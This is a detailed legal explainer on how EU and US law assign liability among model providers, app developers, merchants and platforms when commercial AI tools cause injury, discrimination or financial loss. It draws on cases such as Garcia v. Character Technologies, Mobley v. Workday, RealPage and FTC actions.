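The rule on platforms uses a test from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. A platform meets the test if it lets consumers conclude contracts with traders at a distance and presents the product, or arranges the sale, so that an average consumer would think the platform itself or a trader under its control was supplying it. A platform that meets the test is liable only if it fails to name a responsible business in time.

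A consumer marketplace can meet this test. If it lists another trader's faulty heater under a large marketplace logo, with the trader's name in small grey type, many buyers would think the marketplace was the seller. If the trader's name is prominent throughout, a claim against the marketplace probably fails. A marketplace that stores and dispatches the heater may also be liable as a fulfilment service provider if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there. Some American courts have gone further and treated a marketplace much like a seller.

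A company that only hosts a shop will rarely meet this condition. In the cleaning example, the customer saw the household shop's name on the website and had no reason to think the hosting company was selling her anything.

An app store for merchants does not meet the first condition, because its customers are businesses rather than consumers, and the injured woman never visited it. The platform rule therefore does not cover the company that runs the store, even though it reviewed and listed the app and could have switched it off. She could argue that the company distributes the app, but it would answer that it only introduces merchants to developers who run their own software. If the platform supplies the assistant under its own brand, it counts as a manufacturer, whether or not the platform rule covers it or it distributes the app.

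### Renaming or changing an app

Putting a name on an app has a larger effect under the directive than under the AI Act. A shop that calls a standard chatbot "Ask Anna" usually remains a deployer under the Act, but the directive also treats a business as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on a product. In 2022 the Court of Justice applied the equivalent old rule to Philips after a coffee machine made by a subsidiary caught fire. The Court held that the rule applied simply because Philips had allowed its trademark to appear on the machine.

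A household shop that puts its own logo on the assistant therefore risks being liable as its manufacturer for the €20,000. It could argue that a logo on a chat window only shows customers whose shop they are in, or that the developer had already placed the app on the market. A visible credit to the developer might help, though no court has ruled on this. A shop that has a contractor build its assistant is a manufacturer whatever name appears on the assistant.

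A business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the level of risk.

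Uploading a returns policy or choosing a friendlier tone is not a substantial modification. A merchant who bypasses the app's safety filter so that the app recommends doses of food supplements has very likely made one. If the developer offers a switch that turns the filter off, the developer has consented to the change, and the change remains within its control. The merchant can also avoid liability if the defect lies in a part it did not change.

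An app developer is already the manufacturer of its app, so fine-tuning the model rarely adds much to its liability. Fine-tuning may help the model provider, which can argue that it caused the dangerous answer. A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period, after which the right to compensation normally ends. Within that period, an injured person has three years to bring a claim from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom to sue.

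### Who finally bears the €20,000?

If the defect came from both the developer and the model provider, they are jointly and severally liable for the €20,000, and the directive bars any contract term from reducing what they owe the customer. A liability cap may still determine how the companies divide that amount, because the directive leaves claims between them to national law.

Suppose the developer pays her and then seeks reimbursement from the model provider, whose contract caps its liability at the €40,000 the developer pays it each year. The €20,000 is below the cap. But if the gas had permanently damaged her lungs and the damages were €300,000, the developer could recover at most €40,000 and would bear at least €260,000.

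If she sues the model provider instead, the provider may claim under the developer's indemnity, but it can recover only what a company with eight staff can pay. A court might also refuse to enforce the indemnity for a defect in the provider's own model. Strict liability makes the model provider a useful defendant, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider will bear the final loss.

The directive has one rule to protect small software companies from recourse, but it hardly fits this chain. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product cannot recover from that company if the manufacturer agreed to waive recourse and the software company was a small enterprise. In EU law, that generally means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The rule could protect a five-person firm that supplies a translation tool to a large app company, but in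 the cleaning example the small company built the product and the large one supplied the component. Inside Privacy reports that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out, and that the German government thought existing contract law made it unnecessary.

### The dispute over cost and defects

Businesses object most to the uncertainty. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* argues that the presumptions may in practice reverse the burden of proof, especially for complex products. The law firm, writing from the defendants' side, also notes that the directive does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty". It expects higher litigation costs and reports that insurers are already raising premiums and tightening conditions, but gives no figures. The European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

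The objection is more serious for a general-purpose model. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 questions about household chemicals. A bottle that explodes is legally defective even if only one in 10,000 does. But every copy of the model carries the same small risk, so the error looks more like a feature of the design, and a court may have to decide how much risk the public must accept, for which the directive gives no figure. A court can judge an app for household shops by its fairly narrow job. The model provider sells the same model for thousands of jobs, so it can't easily tell in advance which failures will count as defects.

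The case for protecting injured people starts with the fact that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people they injure, as the recitals point out. The recitals also call liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A customer who had to explain how a language model works internally would almost never win. She must still show that a defect is likely, and the company can respond with its own tests.

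The same argument has come up in the European Parliament, where lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the AI liability rules that the Commission withdrew in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is persuasive about who should pay for an injury. It is less helpful for deciding what counts as a defect, because people agree that a charger should never explode but have not agreed how often a chatbot may be wrong.

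The directive's narrow scope weakens the objection about cost. An assistant that handles returns for a clothing shop may get refunds wrong, but it will hardly ever injure anyone. The risk of liability is greatest for developers whose apps advise on chemicals, medicines, electrical goods or children's products, and they can reduce it by having the app quote the manufacturer's label or decline to answer.

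## Whom can an injured person or a merchant sue in the United States?

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's product liability directive. Each state has its own law on defective products and carelessness, largely developed by judges case by case, so a claim that succeeds in California may fail in Texas. An injured shopper can often sue the app developer directly, and occasionally the model provider. A merchant that has only lost money usually can't, so an American coupon shop would have little more than its contract to rely on.

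### Bad advice as a defective product

Suppose the woman who mixed two cleaning products on an AI assistant's advice lives in Florida and her losses are $100,000. She could claim that the app's design was defective, which in many states means that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, the app could have quoted the manufacturer's label whenever anyone asked about mixing chemicals. She could also claim that the developer failed to warn her, but she must show that a warning would have changed what she did, and the developer will reply that she ignored the warnings on both bottles. If the developer was careless, she could also sue for negligence.

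Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the book's contents were not a product, but added that software that fails to produce the intended result might be a product.

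### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, who had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, let most of the claims go ahead.

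Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on a 2022 Florida decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone. Garcia objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway wrote that the conversations may have harmed Setzer, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

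The Florida shopper's lawyer would therefore base her claim on the missing safeguard and say as little as possible about the sentence that misled her. The developer could fairly reply that her claim is closer to the mushroom book claim than Garcia's was, because a filter for chemical advice controls what the app tells people, while an age check controls who can use it.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole lawsuit. Conway declined to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She also let the negligence claim proceed, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. An app developer that knows its customers ask about chemicals would struggle to deny owing a similar duty of care.

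### When is a model a component?

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app, and provided cloud computing without which the app could not have existed. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the component claim to continue. She noted that it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge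 and substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had researched the dangers of Google's earlier model, and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

Few model providers work this closely with an app developer. A provider that sells standard API access to an eight-person company has not obviously taken part in building the app, so the Florida shopper would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective. A provider that sends engineers to help a customer write its system prompt faces a greater risk of liability. This gives providers a reason to avoid working closely with developers, even those who need help with safety.

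No jury or appeals court considered Garcia's claims. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed "in principle" to settle several similar lawsuits. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but are not required to.

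The Florida shopper might win and still not recover all her damages. Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most such cases, so each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury put 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on the model provider, and the developer had no money, she would get $30,000 of her $100,000 in damages. Under the EU directive, she could claim the full amount from either company if both were liable. Under Florida law, she would also get nothing if the jury found her more than half to blame, which it might well do if she ignored two warning labels.

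### Mobley v. Workday

A software vendor can also be liable as its customer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

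Federal laws against job discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40, since a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The agent in this theory is the company Workday, so it doesn't matter whether software can be an agent.

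Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its hiring tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges but sells it to employers without telling them. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intention. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, and that Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

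The case has not reached trial, and no court has found that Workday discriminated. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest version of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false and its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In July Lin refused to allow an early appeal. The two sides were still gathering evidence, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

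That evidence will not include Workday's bias-testing data. Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the data. A vendor that tests its product through its lawyers may therefore be able to withhold the results from people who sue it.

### From hiring to shops

Lin's reasoning applies most easily to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and its regulations define a creditor to include anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. An app developer whose software scores shoppers for hundreds of merchants arguably fits that definition, and a refused customer might then sue the developer directly, without having to argue that it is the merchant's agent. Whether the Act covers unintentional discrimination is disputed. A claim against the model provider is weaker, because the merchant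 has delegated nothing to it and it may not know that anyone is using its model to score borrowers.

The theory is less useful for ordinary sales. Most consumer laws do not extend liability to "any agent" of a shop, so a customer would have to rely on the general law of agency. That law makes agents liable for their own wrongs, but not normally for contracts they make openly on someone else's behalf. If a support app promises a refund within 90 days, only the shop has to pay it, even if the developer counts as the shop's agent.

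The developer may not count as an agent, because an agent must be subject to its principal's control. Chang argues that Workday's customers keep enough control even though they can't inspect how Workday scores applicants. They can change features, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. A small shop can change some settings and switch an app off, but it can hardly audit the developer and usually learns of a bad answer only after a customer has relied on it.

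A merchant might also try suing the developer under agency law, since agents owe their principals reasonable care. But the parties can limit that duty by contract, and app developers do so.

### Why the coupon shop can't sue for negligence

Suppose the coupon shop and its app developer are both American, and the developer set no maximum discount. The shop's loss is purely economic, and the economic loss rule bars most negligence and strict liability claims for such losses.

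In 1986 the US Supreme Court gave two reasons for the rule in a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. A business can protect itself by contract against a disappointing product, and a manufacturer liable for everyone's lost profits might face unlimited claims. In 2019 California's Supreme Court used similar reasoning to hold that businesses could not sue a gas company in negligence for income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents from their homes near Los Angeles.

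The shop therefore has to sue the developer for breach of contract, and the £600 cap in the developer's terms will usually hold. The shop can't avoid the cap by calling the same mistake negligence. American courts sometimes reject a cap as grossly unfair or refuse to apply it to gross negligence, but they are generally more willing than English courts to enforce standard terms between businesses.

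The shop has no contract with the model provider, and the economic loss rule also blocks most claims for purely financial losses between parties without a contract. In 1979, a California court made an exception for a restaurant that lost business because a building contractor hired by its landlord finished late. The court let the restaurant sue the contractor, partly because the work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant. A model provider that sells access to thousands of developers doesn't intend its work to benefit any particular shop.

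The coupon shop has the best chance of recovering its losses if somebody misled it. If a salesperson lied to the shop by saying the app could never give more than 15% off, the shop could sue for fraud. Some states would also allow a claim if the false statement was only careless. A merchant should keep the sales emails as evidence of what it was told.

The economic loss rule makes good sense for shipping companies that negotiate contracts for turbines, but it is harder to defend for a shop that can't negotiate. Still, abolishing the rule would help shops little if one faulty update bankrupted the small developer they wanted to sue.

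### Is a marketplace a seller?

American courts disagree about whether an online marketplace is liable for other companies' defective products. The main cases, *Oberdorf*, *Bolger*, *Loomis* and *McMillan*, were all against Amazon.

| Case | Injury | Who stored and shipped the product | Was Amazon liable as a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Pennsylvania law, 2019) | A dog collar broke and the lead blinded a woman in one eye | The outside seller | Yes, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, which then settled |
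| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | A laptop battery exploded and burned a woman | Amazon | It could be |
| *Loomis* (California, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire and burned a woman | The outside seller | It could be |
| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | No |

The California courts looked at what Amazon did. It controlled the listing, took the payment, stood between buyer and seller, and set the rules on returns. It could also press sellers to make products safer, and it might be the only business an injured buyer could reach. Storing the goods strengthened the case for liability in *Bolger*, but *Loomis* showed that storage wasn't essential. The Texas Supreme Court instead asked whether Amazon had ever given up title (legal ownership) to the product. Amazon had not, so it was not a seller, even though the remote control came from its warehouse.

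An app store for merchants has some of the same control. Shopify reviews apps, can cut them off, and generally requires developers to bill merchants through its own system. It never takes possession of the app, just as Amazon never took possession of the hoverboard. If a California court accepted that an app is a product, it could plausibly treat the app store as part of the chain of sale. The injured shopper did not buy the app, but many states, including Florida, let foreseeable bystanders sue.

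The better objection is that a shopper rarely needs to sue the app store, because she knows which shop she visited and the shop can tell her who made the app. Her argument is much stronger if the developer is abroad and ignores her letters, since the app store may then be the only solvent business she can practically sue that helped to supply the app. In Texas she would almost certainly lose, because an app store does not give up title to an app that merchants rent by the month.

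Garcia's lawsuit doesn't help with this question. Character.AI was available in Apple's and Google's app stores, but Garcia did not sue Apple, and Conway's ruling on components did not depend on Google's store. The Amazon cases don't help the coupon shop either, because they all concern physical injuries.

### Does section 230 protect AI answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, such as a customer's false review. The protection does not cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information, and a company whose model composes an answer seems to have created at least part of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection for this reason, but the courts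 have not settled the question.

A merchant might argue that the developer's app, not the shop, provided the answer, but this argument looks weak when the merchant supplied the policies behind the answer and presented the assistant as its own. The platform has a better claim to protection, at least for app descriptions that developers write themselves. But the judges in *Oberdorf* allowed claims about Amazon's role in the sale and barred only those about its failure to add or edit warnings in the listing.

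### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would rule out the defence that the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another business. For example, a developer could prove that the merchant typed 80 instead of 8. AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the economic loss rule still applies to the coupon shop's claim.

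Colorado addresses more directly how developers and merchants share liability, but only for important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and lending. It excludes product recommendations, marketing and fraud prevention. The law is likely to cover an app that scores shoppers for instalment credit, but not one that gives away a sofa by mistake.

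Under the Colorado law, the developer of a credit tool must tell merchants about the tool's intended uses, known limits and training data. It must also notify them of updates that are likely to change the results materially, including changes to the model's parameters. A merchant must tell customers that it uses the tool. If it refuses someone credit, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where commercially reasonable. A model provider has the same duties as the developer if it markets its model for such tools, but not if somebody builds the model into one without the provider's actual knowledge.

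According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the state's attorney general enforces these duties, and the law gives refused customers no new right to sue. They can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law then divides liability by fault. Suppose a court awards a refused shopper $50,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault and the merchant 40%. The developer would owe $30,000 and the merchant $20,000. But the developer would owe nothing if the merchant had used a tool intended for marketing to decide who got credit. A law firm's article on Mondaq adds that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists.

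The Colorado law also voids contract terms that indemnify a business for its own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). The developer of a biased credit tool therefore can't make its merchants cover its share of the liability. The ban applies to promises to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless", but it is less clear whether it would stop a developer from capping what it owes a merchant.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect.

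### Congress and the White House

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would treat AI systems as products under a national liability law and let injured people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A merchant that installed a standard support app and used it normally would do neither, but it could still be liable under state law for what the app told customers.

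The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers' liability to deployers, which might help merchants more than any of the new legal claims it would create. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal to override them. Lowenstein Sandler says the order complicated Colorado's position, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override state AI laws, but it has not yet passed a general override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An override limited to AI-specific laws could remove AB 316 and Colorado's new rules, but it would leave the ordinary law of negligence and defective products,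 on which Garcia mainly relied.

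## Whom have regulators held responsible?

Much of the harm from commercial AI never reaches a court because each customer loses too little to sue or never notices the loss. A shopper who pays 7% more than her neighbour for the same groceries, for example, has no way of knowing. A regulator can investigate without waiting for a complaint and can choose which business in the chain to pursue.

### Businesses that used AI

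In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers with tens of thousands of images, many of them low quality, and produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC, employees followed innocent people around stores, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

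Two outside vendors supplied the facial recognition technology, but the FTC charged only Rite Aid. It accused the company of an unfair practice, which US law defines as one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC faulted Rite Aid mostly for failing to check the technology. The company never asked either vendor how accurate it was, did not track false matches and did not train its staff properly. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The ban now has little practical effect because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

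A small shop could do most of what Rite Aid failed to do. It could ask a vendor for test results, count errors and tell staff that the system makes mistakes. The case leaves open what happens to a shop that asks for test results and gets a false or empty answer.

Massachusetts used a similar argument in July 2025 against Earnest, a student loan company whose AI models helped decide who got a loan and on what terms. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that Earnest broke consumer protection and fair lending laws by failing to test its models for unequal effects on different groups. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Another rule automatically refused people because of their immigration status.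 Earnest also sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies on its use of AI and report regularly to the state. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

A merchant that rents a credit tool could face the same charge but would find it much harder to test the tool. A shop that offers instalments to 200 customers a year refuses too few of them to reveal a pattern, and US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race for this kind of credit. A developer that scores customers for hundreds of shops has far more data and could estimate the effect statistically.

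### Instacart's price tests

Instacart is both a platform and a vendor because it delivers groceries from other companies' stores and owns Eversight, a pricing tool that retailers could use to run tests on its platform. In 2025 Consumer Reports and two other nonprofits had 437 volunteers fill identical baskets at the same time and analysed 193 of the submissions. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Some prices differed by as much as 23%, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

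The study did not show that Instacart used personal data to choose the prices, and Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to test groups at random. Random assignment matters legally because the obvious objection to personalised pricing is that a business exploits what it knows about a customer, which a random test doesn't do. Shoppers may still feel cheated, and some might have bought elsewhere if they had known about the test.

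Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into Eversight, according to The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism*. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, though Consumer Reports (2025) says it still allows tests of discounts and promotions. In January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded information from Instacart under a state law that requires online retailers to disclose when they use customers' data to set prices, according to Reuters' *New York AG demands Instacart hand over information about price tests* (2026). That law may not apply to the tests if the groups really were random.

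No authority has found the tests unlawful. Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in December 2025 over an FTC accusation, unrelated to AI, that it advertised "free delivery" and then charged service fees. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on deceptive and unfair personalised pricing, which Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026) summarises. In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The orders are for a market study and contain no accusations. James points out that the FTC's previous study, in 2024, covered companies that sell pricing tools, whereas the new one covers businesses that may use them.

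It isn't obvious who would be responsible if such a test broke the law. Instacart said ten retail partners were using Eversight but did not name them. The nonprofits found varying prices for Target's goods, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't directly share pricing information with it. A shop may therefore get the blame for a price that another company's software set.

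### Companies that sold AI tools

The FTC's case against Rytr tested how far a vendor is responsible for its customers' deception. Rytr sells an AI writing service that, at the time, could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving others the means to deceive consumers and of unfairly offering a tool that produced detailed reviews whether or not they were accurate. Rytr settled under an order banning it from selling any review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside and said Rytr had broken no law.

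The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception. They fit shop apps fairly well:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, such as a sales app that comes with false "only two left" messages.
- The product is inherently deceptive, such as an app whose only function is to invent purchase notifications.
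- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive, for example because a merchant asked it for help with writing fake reviews.

The original complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one, which was a good reason to doubt the case. The order's other argument is less convincing. It repeats FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's comparison of Rytr to makers of pencils, paper and typewriters, but a pencil maker doesn't compose the review or have a record of how many each customer wrote. An app developer that runs its software on its own servers often has such records, which make it easier to prove what the developer had reason to know. The FTC also relied on President Trump's policy of removing burdens on AI innovation, so a later administration could return to the earlier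 view.

Vendors have been in more trouble with regulators for claims about their own products. Rytr was one of five cases in the FTC's 2024 campaign, Operation AI Comply, and Reed Smith notes that three of the others involved deceptive business opportunities. Those companies promised customers income from online stores that AI would supposedly help run. The FTC ordered the fifth company, DoNotPay, to stop advertising its service as a substitute for a human lawyer (Di Giacomo, *Is Your Business Liable for What Your AI Chatbot Tells Customers?*).

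Air AI is the clearest example of a vendor accused of harming small businesses. It sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace customer service staff, along with business coaching and licences to resell its services. According to the FTC (2025), it promised buyers large earnings, and refunds if they didn't earn enough, but rarely paid the refunds. Some buyers, many of them small business owners, lost as much as $250,000. The FTC relied on the general ban on deception and on specific rules for telemarketing and selling business opportunities.

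Victims may recover little even when a case succeeds. In March 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with a judgment of $18 million, most of it suspended because the company and its owners could not pay. They were to pay $50,000, which was less than 0.3% of the judgment and was one-fifth of what a single buyer may have lost. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities, but it needed a judge's signature to take effect.

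A private lawsuit has gone further than the FTC in holding a vendor responsible for its software's decisions. SafeRent scores rental applicants. In 2022 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a government housing voucher, sued it after a landlord rejected her because of her score. She and other tenants alleged that SafeRent relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which would have covered much of the rent, and that this discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that it was not the landlord and made no housing decisions. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the tenants' reading of the law, and in 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claim proceed.

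SafeRent settled in November 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. For five years, it may not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent body has validated the method. Earnest paid a similar amount, but its settlement changed only its own lending, whereas SafeRent's affects landlords across the country who use its scores. A case against one landlord would have left the others using the same score.

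### RealPage and the landlords

Pricing software can make the vendor and its customers liable together. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. Landlords gave the company private information about their actual rents and empty flats, and the software pooled it to advise competing landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, and they later added six large landlords as defendants. They argued that the landlords' agreements to share information through RealPage unlawfully restricted competition, even if no landlord ever spoke to another.

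The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Under the proposal, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and it may train its models only on private data at least a year old. It must also accept a monitor, but it paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage has since argued that the deal makes the states' own claims moot. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

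Landlords, meanwhile, have paid to settle rent-fixing cases. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). In a separate case brought by the District of Columbia, two landlords settled for $1.4 million and agreed to change how they set rents (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*), and two more settled for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

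Tenants' own lawsuits produced nearly $360 million, about twenty times the $17.7 million from the three public settlements with landlords just mentioned. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements of tenants' claims against RealPage and landlords. They cover people who rented a home priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies deny wrongdoing.

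The same theory could apply to shops. Suppose twenty competing bicycle shops give their sales records to one pricing app, which uses all the records to recommend prices to each shop. The developer designed the arrangement, but each shop chose to join and gained from higher prices. A shop whose app uses only competitors' public prices faces much less legal risk. Since January 2026, California's competition law has expressly covered anyone who uses or distributes a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. Merchants therefore have good reason to ask whether a pricing app uses other customers' private data, which most developers can easily answer.

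### Amazon as a distributor

The main public case against a platform did not involve AI. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of other sellers' goods that it stored and shipped. The case covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, hairdryers without protection against electrocution and children's nightwear that broke fire safety rules. Amazon argued that it only provided logistics, which the Consumer Product Safety Act exempts. The Commission said Amazon did much more than that, such as handling returns and having some control over prices.

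In January 2025 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and refund those who proved they had destroyed or returned the goods. Amazon asked a federal court in March 2025 to overturn the order. The order concerns a regulatory duty to remove dangerous goods, which is separate from the injury claims on which American courts disagree.

The reasoning would be hard to extend to an app store for merchants, because the Act covers consumer products and an app store has no warehouse. But the Commission looked at what Amazon did and gave little weight to how Amazon described itself. An authority that took the same approach to app stores would look at reviews, billing and the power to switch off an app.

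### Model providers

Authorities have pursued model providers over how they describe and test their systems. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned its chatbot's users clearly enough that answers might be false, which could be an unfair commercial practice. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year without fining DeepSeek or finding that it had broken the law. In return, DeepSeek made binding promises to give clearer warnings, including in Italian, and to work on reducing false answers. It risks a fine of up to €10 million if it breaks them.

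The case concerned DeepSeek's own chatbot, which the public uses directly. A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant about a coat never sees the model provider's website, so she would miss a warning posted there. If the same duty applies to a shop's assistant, the merchant or the app developer would have to give the warning.

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out two legal theories, one of which is unfair competition under a broad state law against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

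The other theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. States have used it against polluters, makers of lead paint and opioid companies. It doesn't require a contract between the company and the people it harms, and a court can order the company to remove the danger. But using it to regulate products is controversial. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, saying the state had stretched nuisance law too far. California's courts have been more receptive, at least in the lead paint case. No court has yet ruled on the claims against OpenAI.

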